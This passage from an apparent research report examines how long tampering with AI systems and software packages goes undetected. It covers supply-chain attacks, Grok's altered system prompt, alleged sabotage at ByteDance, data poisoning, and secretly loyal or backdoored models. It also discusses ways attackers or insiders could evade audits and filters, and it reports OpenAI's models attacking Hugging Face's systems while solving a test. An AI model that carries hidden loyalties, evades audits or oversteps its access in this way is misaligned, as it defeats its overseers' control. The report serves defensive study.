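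PyPI removed all 219 packages, but removal didn't help people who had already installed them. About 94% of the packages ran their attack during installation, so the harm began within moments of the download. In terms of Schwartau's rule, protection time was close to zero, and every hour it took to detect and respond to the packages exposed more users.

Other organisations keep copies of the registry, called mirrors, so that nearby users can download packages faster. The same study found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors. Most of these can't have been among the 219, so some mirrors had probably been offering old malicious packages for a long time. Two mirror operators, Tsinghua and Tencent, removed the packages after the researchers told them. The original publisher's repair doesn't automatically reach mirrors, just as it doesn't automatically reach fine-tuned copies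 of a backdoored model.

A package can also become malicious after somebody has checked it. *CHASE* describes harmless packages that turn malicious in an update and a PyPI policy that lets a new owner take over the name of an abandoned package. A company that checks packages only when it first adopts them won't detect either change.

### Dwell time, by who finds the intruder

Statistics on intrusions into company networks are much better. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an attacker is present before being detected, was 14 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in just over half of these cases. An outsider such as a security company or the police alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in 14%.

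Intrusions that victims discovered themselves had a median dwell time of nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them, according to an article on longform.social. Victims may find the clumsier intruders themselves while outsiders find the more careful ones, so better internal monitoring would not necessarily save a victim 16 days. The gap still matters for AI because customers and outside researchers often can't examine a company's weights or training data, and may take even longer to notice tampering than outsiders take to notice ordinary intrusions.

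The overall median is a poor guide to tampering because it includes attackers who announced themselves. Attackers did so in 44% of ransomware cases, since they can't collect a ransom from a victim who doesn't know about the attack. Somebody who plants a backdoor or a secret loyalty wants to stay undetected. Espionage cases, with a median of 122 days, are a closer comparison, as are the cases of North Korean IT workers, which had the same median and which Kutscher groups with insider threats.

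Often one criminal group breaks into a system and another steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders who hope to respond before the handover now have to automate their response.

### Cases that nobody discovers

Tampering that nobody discovers has no recorded duration, so the median duration of discovered cases underestimates the median for all cases. The error grows with the share of cases that go undiscovered.

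Suppose 100 intrusions take place and defenders discover 70, half of them within 14 days. The published median, which counts only discovered intrusions, would be 14 days, but by then defenders have found only 35 of the 100. The true median is the time it takes to find 50, which is about 25 days if the discovery times of the 70 follow an exponential distribution. If defenders never find more than half of the intrusions, there is no true median, although the published one might still be 14 days.

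Recent years also look better than they should because attacks can go undiscovered for years. The credential-stealing package on PyPI was uploaded in 2021, but a 2023 study of malicious packages would have left it out because nobody discovered it until late 2024. Similarly, a model poisoned in 2025 may not be discovered until 2028.

A one-off scan of everything on a hub is biased differently, toward long-lived files, because a file that stays up for a year is much more likely to be there on the day of the scan than one that stays up for a day. The average duration of the files it finds is therefore too long, and the scan still misses files that the scanner can't recognise.

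A large share of backdoors in weights could stay hidden. In detection experiments, scanners do well on fixed triggers and badly on subtle ones, so the first recorded cases will probably be the ones that are easy to detect. A short median dwell time for tampered models would then reflect the detectors' limits more than the attackers' ability to stay hidden.

### Silent changes that no attacker made

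AI services also change by accident, and the developer's deployment records then show when the change began. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026 that also made the service behave in ways the company didn't intend. The dates show how long a leading developer took to notice and undo changes it wasn't looking for.

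| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; rollout complete 16 to 18 September | 30; 42 to 44 |
| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of tokens in Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
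| The same fault in Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 or 18 |
| The coding agent reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new line in the system prompt told the agent to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The reduction in default reasoning wasn't silent, since Anthropic explained it to users in the product. Anthropic reversed it because users disliked the result. Without it, and counting the compiler fault only until its first rollback, the median is 9 or 10 days. Five incidents at one company are too few to generalise from, and faults that nobody noticed are missing here too. Some faults end sooner, such as an earlier problem that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

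Most of the delay came before the engineers knew the cause. They rolled back the setting behind the stray characters on the day they identified it, and they reverted the system prompt as soon as a test showed that it was doing harm. The misrouted requests were an exception. Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September but took another 12 to 14 days to finish deploying it across its own service and two cloud providers. For a large service, time to repair therefore includes the time it takes to update every copy.

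Customers learned about the problem later than the company did. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the faults on 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began, and gave 4 September as the date the misrouting ended. A customer who rechecked only the answers up to that date would have missed those from the rest of the rollout, though few of them may have been affected.

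Users had noticed much sooner. They began reporting worse answers in early August, when the misrouting affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

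Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in a test score. As a rough example, suppose a model normally passes 70% of 500 tasks. If a fault affects 0.8% of the tasks and makes them all fail, the score drops by about half a point, but chance alone can easily move it by two points. If the tasks are independent, the developer would need about 50,000 in each run to distinguish that drop from noise, compared with about 1,900 for a drop of three points. Even the largest test a developer could practically run would be far too small to detect a backdoor that affects one request in a million.

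After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the live service. In 2026, its engineers quickly confirmed that the underlying model service was unaffected, but neither their tests nor their own use of the coding agent initially reproduced the problems users reported. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated internal experiments then helped hide it, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to be brief had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

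Better tools might shorten such searches. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. But Opus 4.7 needed access to all the related code, and the engineers already knew which changes to give it.

Deliberate tampering could take more or less time to find than these faults. Ordinary users ran into the faults every day and complained, whereas a backdoor would not affect most users. An attacker would also try to hide the change and might delete the records showing when it began. On the other hand, Anthropic had approved all six changes, so a comparison with the approved version would have found nothing wrong. If an intruder had added the same line to the system prompt, an automatic comparison could have caught it within minutes. The 4 to 30 days for the silent faults are therefore a guide to how long a developer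 needs when its only evidence is the model's behaviour.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot's answers contain material from a known group of websites. One such group is the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that later research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites connected to the network.

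A citation shows that the network's pages can reach users, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything from them in training. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can cite a page published the day before. This matters for repair because blocking a website from search results is much quicker than retraining a model. Researchers could distinguish the effects of search from those of training by asking the same questions with web search on and off. To learn how long the influence lasts, they would also have to repeat the questions every few months. They would need to record which version of each chatbot answered, because a change could come from a new model, a new search filter or new articles on the network's sites.

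### How quickly organisations think they could stop

Once someone discovers tampering, the next delay is the time the organisation takes to switch the system off. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Some 56% didn't know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

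The 56% may overstate the problem, because respondents worked in auditing, governance, privacy and other roles as well as security, and some who didn't know the answer may have colleagues who do. But someone would have to find those colleagues during an incident, and 20% of respondents didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

The 32% of respondents who said they could stop an AI system within an hour were giving estimates, most of which probably have little testing behind them. Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Even if all of those people were among the 32%, five in eight of that group had no documented, regularly tested process. A drill could easily produce a different time, for instance if the only person with permission to stop the system is on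 holiday, or if other software fails when the system stops.

Halting a system only contains the damage, and the poll suggests that many organisations would also struggle with the repair. According to ISACA, only 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 39% were as confident in how it manages the data its AI systems use. A company with poor data records might stop a tampered model within minutes but be unable to tell which earlier version is safe to use.

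## Known cases of tampering and how long each lasted

Few incidents of tampering with AI systems are publicly documented in enough detail to show how long they lasted. Four have usable dates: the alleged sabotage of model training at ByteDance, a change to the Grok chatbot's instructions, and attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, two software packages that AI developers use. None of the four is a confirmed case of poisoned training data or edited weights, so they are mainly evidence about tampering with the software and settings around a model.

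### Ultralytics: four malicious releases

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for recognising objects in images. In August 2024, the security researcher Adnan Khan told the developers about a flaw in their automated build system, which checks proposed changes and packages new versions. The flaw let a stranger run commands there by proposing a change. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the developers fixed the flaw the same day but reintroduced it ten days later. It then stayed open for more than three months, whereas Majumdar and Chavan's game assumes that repairs last.

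Someone began testing an attack on the evening of 3 December, and the first malicious version of the package appeared on PyPI about 22 hours later. It mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people who installed it, which was easy to notice because mining takes a lot of computing power. Just under three hours after the upload, a user complained that Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, had blocked their account for mining. Nearly six hours after that, somebody reported that the package on PyPI didn't match the public source code. The malicious version came down 12 hours and 24 minutes after it went up.

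The next release, three and a half hours later, also contained the miner. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that the attacker had altered the build system's cache, which stores files for reuse, and that the new release picked up the altered files from there. This is a small-scale example of the poisoned master copy problem, because rebuilding the package reinstalled the attacker's change. The second release was removed after an hour. According to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, an Ultralytics developer told users that 8.3.40, the last version before the attack, was safe.

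While inside the build system, the attacker had also stolen a token, a credential for publishing on PyPI. On 7 December, two more malicious versions were uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the build system. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, attributes this to the developers' failure to replace stolen tokens. Khan publicly identified both versions as malicious about an hour and a half after the second upload, but they stayed up for another six hours.

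The incident lasted 61 hours from the first malicious upload to the last removal, and at least one malicious version was available for about 22 of those hours. The two releases between the waves appear to have been clean, since PyPI doesn't list them among the affected versions. So the developers had published a clean package while the attacker could still replace it.

Provenance records helped investigators work out what had happened. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the records for the first two versions showed that they had come through Ultralytics' normal build system, so the attacker must have altered either the source code or the build. The last two versions had no such records, which pointed to a direct upload. Installation software that rejected packages without provenance records would have blocked the last two versions but accepted the first two, just as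 a signature check accepts a model altered before signing.

### LiteLLM: stolen credentials and an accidental crash

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use AI models from many companies. Its build system ran the security scanner Trivy without specifying which version to use. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe that a compromised version of Trivy stole their PyPI publishing credentials (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). The first malicious version of LiteLLM went up at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and a second followed 13 minutes later. Both versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them and sent these to the attacker.

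FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers noticed this theft, which could have happened without symptoms. A mistake in the second version made the malware start endless copies of itself, and the machine crashed. FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and told LiteLLM's developers. The owner's account closed a public warning on LiteLLM's page, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker controlled the account.

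The security firm Trend Micro seems too pessimistic when it argues, in *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code, and that they would still be stealing secrets. The same stolen-credentials campaign produced malicious versions of another package, telnyx, and PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload. PyPI mentions no crash in that case. But people may have been looking harder than usual, because the two attacks had a common cause.

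Sources disagree on how long the LiteLLM incident lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package, which stops people from installing it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour and 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour and 12 minutes until the quarantine, allowing for rounding. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because LiteLLM's would put the quarantine before anyone had reported the package. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM combined.

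Repair took much longer. LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its credentials and compared the contents of earlier releases with the public source code. On 27 March it published a list of versions it had verified as safe, and on 30 March it released a new version from a rebuilt build system. Customers who had installed a malicious version could easily return to a clean one, but they also had to replace every password and key that had been on the affected computer and look for anything else the malware had left behind. Customers who used LiteLLM's official server image were not affected, because the image specifies the exact version of each package to install.

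### Grok and ByteDance: changes from inside the company

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up the theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so even when a user had asked only about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

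The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened. Even then, outsiders couldn't be sure how much the change had affected. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

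The claim that the change was unauthorised comes from xAI itself, which said that whoever made the change had circumvented the usual review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In February, after Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI co-founder had similarly blamed a rogue employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI reversed the February change without fixing the weakness that had allowed it.

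After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. It also promised stricter checks on changes and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, but only if Grok is running on the published version.

xAI's repair was as simple as Anthropic's removal of the instruction to be brief from its coding agent's prompt. Anthropic needed four days, though, because the harm was much harder to see than Grok's strange answers.

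ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern of altering code to disrupt the training of its models in June and July 2024. The alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August. It says the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects or other business.

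Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and that a Beijing court accepted the case. The dates are therefore one side's allegations, not court findings, and they are imprecise. If the tampering began in June and the dismissal came in August, the gap was 32 to 91 days. It is unclear what alerted the company. Training runs also fail because of ordinary mistakes, so colleagues could easily mistake this kind of sabotage for a bug for some time.

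### Incidents that nobody can time reliably

An altered version of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, reached customers in 2025. The attacker used an access token with overly broad permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's public source code, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included it. A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives 23 July as the date of the announcement, but doesn't give the dates of the attacker's change or the altered release. Without those dates, we can't tell how long the code went unnoticed.

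That announcement originally said that security researchers had reported an attempted change and that it hadn't affected any end users. AWS updated it two days later to say that customers did receive the code, but that it never ran. AWS had already released a clean version when it first published the announcement. Withdrawing version 1.84.0 didn't remove it from computers that already had it, so AWS asked customers to update the extension on those computers, along with any copies they had made of it.

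Evidence for tampering with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained the model on it, and that the text then allowed users to bypass the model's safety guardrails. If so, it would be the only case in this section of poisoned training data in a widely used language model. However, their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm the claim, someone would have to show that the model learned the text in training rather than finding it through a web search. No dates are confirmed for when the text went up, when DeepSeek collected it or when anyone noticed its effect.

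The dates of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face are well documented, but it isn't a known case of tampering with a model. OpenAI's models attacked the company's systems from 9 to 13 July while trying to solve a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had connected its models to the attack only on 20 July (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Attribution therefore took 11 days from the start of the attack, even though OpenAI was also investigating.

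Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the attack altered any public model, dataset or hosted application, and says the company checked that its published software was clean. Hugging Face later reported no unauthorised changes to its code or build process. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings don't show that the attacker lacked the access to make changes.

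### The timelines side by side

The table covers the four incidents with usable dates. It lists the Ultralytics releases separately because users and researchers discovered them at different times. Times for Ultralytics and LiteLLM are in UTC. The LiteLLM detection and containment times come from adding PyPI's intervals to the first upload time.

| Case | What changed | Access used | Start | First noticed, and by whom | Contained | Repaired |
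|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (alleged) | Code for training models | An intern's position inside the company | June 2024 | By August 2024; unclear who noticed | By August 2024, when the intern was out of the company | Unknown |
| Ultralytics, version 8.3.41 | Image-recognition package | Build-system flaw open to outsiders | 4 December 2024, 20:51 | 23:46, a user whose account Google had blocked | 5 December, 09:15 | No; the next release was malicious too |
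| Ultralytics, version 8.3.42 | The same package | Altered files left in the build system | 5 December 2024, 12:47 | Users, at an unknown time | 13:47 | Only partly; a stolen token still worked |
| Ultralytics, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | The same package | Stolen publishing token | 7 December 2024, 01:41 | By 04:00, an outside researcher | 10:09 | Unknown |
| Grok | System prompt | Permission to edit the prompt, bypassing review (xAI's account) | 14 May 2025, about 03:15 Pacific time | The same day, users | Within a few hours | In the same step |
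| LiteLLM | Package for connecting to AI models | Stolen publishing credentials | 24 March 2026, 10:39 | About 11:58, an outside company | About 13:11 (LiteLLM's account: about 11:20) | 27 March (verified older versions); 30 March (new release) |

Visible misbehaviour was discovered sooner. Grok's strange answers, the cryptocurrency miner and the crash caused by LiteLLM all attracted attention within hours, whereas the alleged sabotage at ByteDance went on for weeks. The visible cases also had far more people who could notice them. Grok's replies were public, and thousands of people install popular packages every day, while only a company's own staff can normally see its training code. Four incidents are too few to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of having many users.

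A program that automatically compared published packages with their public source code might have caught some of this tampering sooner, possibly within minutes, without anyone having to notice a symptom. Ultralytics' package differed from its public source code from the first malicious upload, but nobody reported the mismatch for nearly nine hours. The malicious versions of LiteLLM also had no matching release in the project's public source code. The comparison would not have helped with Amazon Q, because the attacker put malicious code in the public source code itself.

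Tampering can also do a lot of damage even when it is detected quickly. The LiteLLM malware, like most malicious packages, did its harm almost immediately, so early detection protected only people who hadn't yet installed it. By contrast, stopping the Ultralytics miner after three hours would have prevented most of its electricity use.

Outsiders noticed first in three of the four incidents, and outside researchers also reported the change to Amazon Q. In the Ultralytics case, an automated monitor reacted early, but it belonged to Google and treated the victims as offenders. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the July intrusion. In Mandiant's investigations of ordinary network intrusions, victims found the first evidence about half the time. The difference may come from how incidents become public, since a company has little reason to announce an unauthorised edit to its system prompt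 if it catches the edit before anybody sees the effect.

The gap between containment and repair depended on what the attacker had changed. For Grok, deleting the added text stopped the harm and restored the clean version. For LiteLLM, PyPI contained the attack 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report, but LiteLLM took at least 50 times as long to publish verified versions. Most of that extra time went into finding out how the attacker had got in and what else they might have changed. Ultralytics had not finished that work when its first malicious version came down, nine and a half hours after the first complaint, so the attacker was able to publish more. The last came down 58 hours after that complaint.

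As far as is publicly known, none of these repairs involved retraining a model. The table therefore includes nothing like the weeks or months of repeated training in the invented examples, and the durations in its last column are probably a poor guide to incidents that require retraining.

These cases provide little evidence of how much work the attackers did. The Ultralytics attacker went from first trial to malicious release in less than a day, and removing all the malicious versions from PyPI took more than twice as long. The attacker's time doesn't include learning about the flaw, though a public notice had described it since August. Whoever compromised Trivy may have worked much longer, but could use that work against many victims, including at least LiteLLM and telnyx, each of which had to make its own repairs.

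One easy precaution, suggested by PyPI, is to set installation software to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. All the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM came down within 13 hours, so this delay would have kept users from installing any of them. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless the user made an exception for them. If everyone waited, no user would run into a crash or a blocked account in the first three days, so detection would depend on the researchers who scan new uploads.

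### Why these cases don't give a rate

No one can calculate the rate of tampering, because there is no count of incidents or of the systems that attackers could have altered. Records of tampering also omit undiscovered cases, as do statistics on dwell time.

Not all discovered incidents become public. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), it is unusual for a company in China to take an intern to court, particularly for so much money. If ByteDance had only dismissed the intern, the case might have attracted far less attention. Attacks on public packages are harder to keep quiet because the developers have to warn their users, so these attacks probably seem more common relative to sabotage inside companies than they are.

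Adding rows wouldn't necessarily add much information. Three of the rows come from one attack on Ultralytics, and telnyx would have been a second row for the campaign that hit LiteLLM. Outsiders noticed first in three of the four incidents. Even if the four were independent and a random sample of all tampering, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

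## Expert analyses of the design choices that shift the balance

Much of an attack's outcome depends on choices the developer makes beforehand about what to record, who can approve a change and how to release a model. Experts have argued for several such choices, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

### Three safeguards and what happens without them

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a research note by Tom Davidson, who describes it as rough. He worries that attackers could plant a secret loyalty in a model that can do AI research as well as human experts, and that the model could then pass the loyalty on to successors it helps train. Davidson thinks today's models aren't capable enough for this to be catastrophic, but he also thinks defences take time to develop.

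He sorts developers by three safeguards, which he combines into three plans.

| Plan | Prevents swapping of deployed models | Audits trained models | Logs all training data against tampering | Attack to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poison that passes both the data filters and the audit |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Poison that nobody recorded |
| C | No | Yes | No | Replacing the audited model with another |

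Under Plan A, the company can filter all the data before training and search it again during the audit. Davidson thinks this gives the defender a strong advantage. But he thinks someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to design harmless-looking data that still plants a loyalty, so he suggests that companies treat data created during training with extra caution.

Without the log, an insider can add data that the filters never see, and the auditors have only the finished model to examine. Anthropic's auditing game supports this part of the argument, because its auditors found the hidden goal only when they had both the weights and the training data. Davidson expects that Plan B will not be enough in the long run.

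Under Plan C, the attacker can fine-tune a separate copy of the model, or write a new system prompt for it, and deploy the result without poisoning anything. Even an excellent audit would then cover a model that customers aren't using. Better auditing can't fix this, so Davidson calls it purely a problem of information security.

Davidson suspects frontier AI companies are currently at Plan C, but gives no evidence. The Grok incident is consistent with his suspicion, since xAI says somebody bypassed its review and changed the live system prompt. But that was one company in 2025, and outsiders know little about the controls at the others. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering easier.

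If he is right about the present, companies should probably start by preventing swaps. Signing and hash checks take little work compared with logging all training data, and an audit is of little use without them.

### Banerjee's five advantages, tested against an executive

Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI, which accidentally learns goals its developers didn't intend. He worries most about attacks by states and by the senior executives and technical leaders of AI companies. Executives can access the training machines and bypass monitoring. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Of Banerjee's five reasons for thinking secret loyalties are easier to defend against, some hold up much better than others when the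 attacker is an executive.

The first is that defenders can rehearse the attack. If an attacker has a method for planting a loyalty, the company can use the same method on its own models and learn what traces it leaves. Zeng and colleagues did this when they built their detector for Lazarus. Banerjee himself calls this a weak claim, since such traces may not exist. The company must also guess the method and have about as much skill and computing power as the attacker. An executive who knows which attacks the auditors have rehearsed can choose a different one.

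Banerjee's second reason is that the company only has to monitor what people ask its AI systems to do. He expects the attacker to need an automated AI researcher for the technical work, and to have to instruct it in fairly plain language. But malicious instructions can look like research, as Papailiopoulos's legitimate request to Claude Code shows. An executive might also be able to avoid the logging, so this reason seems the weakest of the five against an insider.

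The third reason is that a loyalty in one company's model probably won't be present in another's, so the models can check each other. This reason is stronger, because an executive has no authority over a competitor's model. But Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check its model. Customers also couldn't detect a loyalty that acts only inside the company, for example while the model helps train its successor.

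His fourth reason is that catching an attacker once can be enough. The company can dismiss the person, support a prosecution and retrain the model with more confidence, whereas with misaligned AI there is nobody to remove and the next training run may go wrong in the same way. If the suspect is an executive, though, the investigators may report to them. The evidence may also be ambiguous. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay that compares planted goals with accidental ones, suggests that a model could become loyal to its maker's chief executive by accident, so such a loyalty would be less incriminating than one to an obscure engineer. To tell whether someone planted the loyalty, the company would need records of who changed the training data.

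The same essay argues that attackers with careers, reputations and freedom to lose can be deterred, unlike accidental training faults. This applies strongly to executives if they expect to be caught and punished. The deterrence condition in Majumdar and Chavan's game leaves out punishment, so it may understate how easily a company could deter its executives.

The last reason is that auditors can list the people and organisations a model might be loyal to. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone with inside access to training would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, agrees that a list helps but notes that each check takes a lot of work, because auditors have to test the model in many situations and distinguish favouritism from chance.

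In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher spent an average of 24 minutes on each model. If each check took that long, checking 25 candidates would take 10 hours and checking 2,000 would take 800. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking the longer list would also put about 20 innocent people under suspicion.

Auditors could list the people a model might be loyal to, pose as each one, and see whether the model becomes more willing to help. The essay on planted and accidental goals proposes this but concedes that a competent attacker would have trained the model to resist obvious versions of the test. Questioning failed to expose the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in a model. The list is still useful against an executive, whose name would be on it, as long as the auditors don't report to that executive.

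### Logging what goes into a model

A provenance log mainly speeds up repair, because the company can see which data to remove and which checkpoint came before it. The log can also speed up detection by giving auditors records to search, and it makes tampering harder for an insider, who can't easily add data without recording it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging the source and date of each web page, every filter or change applied to it, and which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. They suggest storing the data where nobody can overwrite it. At four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, that is about $8,000 a month, far less than the tens of millions of dollars a large training run can cost. Most of the expense probably comes from getting every team to use the log.

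A complete record of the training itself is much more expensive. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights at every step, along with the data and settings used. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so saving 100,000 steps would produce 200,000 terabytes of data, which would cost about $4 million a month to store. Saving only the data and settings and repeating the training when necessary would be cheaper, but training doesn't give exactly the same result each time, so auditors might be unable to tell tampering from ordinary variation.

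A log also doesn't show whether the data is poisoned. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, which Kwon describes, Draganov and colleagues had a model that favoured the United Kingdom write answers to general questions. They removed every explicit reference to the country, yet other models trained on the answers still came to favour it. A judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked couldn't filter out the poison. This is strong evidence against defences that rely on reading the data. A log of which model wrote each answer would still help, because the company could remove everything a suspect model wrote without having to identify the poisoned answers. Kwon notes that favouring a country is much simpler than scheming on its behalf, and that nobody knows whether the method could plant a full secret loyalty.

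Nobody has measured how much time a provenance log saves after a real case of data poisoning. The closest evidence comes from software packages, where PyPI's records helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack tell a compromised build from a direct upload.

### Requiring a second person's approval

Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to approve changes to training data, the filters that screen it, and deployed models. This makes an attack harder because the attacker has to corrupt or deceive another person. If an attacker had a 10% chance of secretly recruiting any given employee, the chance of recruiting both approvers would be 1%, assuming the two chances are independent. That assumption is doubtful if an executive chooses the second approver or can dismiss them.

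Approval also only helps if the second person recognises a harmful change. The bug that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning passed both human and automated review, even though nobody had tried to disguise it. For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the company also plant known malicious samples that the filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have weakened the filter. This check can shorten the time it takes to detect tampering that the approvers missed.

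Requiring two people to approve each change slows work, and Banerjee and Aarne say that such friction keeps companies from adopting many security measures. The requirement could also delay repairs. A company could avoid some of that delay by letting one person restore a version that two people had already approved, while still requiring two for anything new. An insider could misuse this exception to bring back a version with a known weakness, so the company would need to remove unsafe versions from the approved list.

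These arguments come from general security practice, and no experiment has measured how much a second approver reduces tampering with AI models. The Grok incident shows only that a review process gives little protection if one person can bypass it.

### Waiting before using data and releasing in stages

A delay between collecting data and training on it lengthens the protection time in Schwartau's rule, so people have longer to find the poison before it can do harm. This works best for data that many people watch, such as Wikipedia, where even a day's delay should give editors time to remove most vandalism. It does little about pages on an attacker's own website, because nobody else is likely to correct them. The company in the invented case waited more than ten weeks between collecting the poisoned pages and training on them, but nobody used the time to look for poison.

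The drawback of a delay is older data. A month's delay hardly matters for a model that takes half a year to train, but it would ruin a retrieval store used to answer questions about the news. The evidence for delays comes from software packages such as Ultralytics and LiteLLM, and nobody has tested a delay against poisoned training data.

Staged release means giving a new model to a small share of customers first. If they notice a problem, the other customers never encounter it. But with fewer users, it may take longer for anyone to notice. Suppose a coding assistant handles ten million projects a month and one in a million contains the trigger for a backdoor. At full release, about ten projects a month would trigger it. If only 1% of customers had the model, that would fall to about one project every ten months. A one-month trial would have roughly a 10% chance of triggering the backdoor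 at all, and even then the customer might not notice anything wrong.

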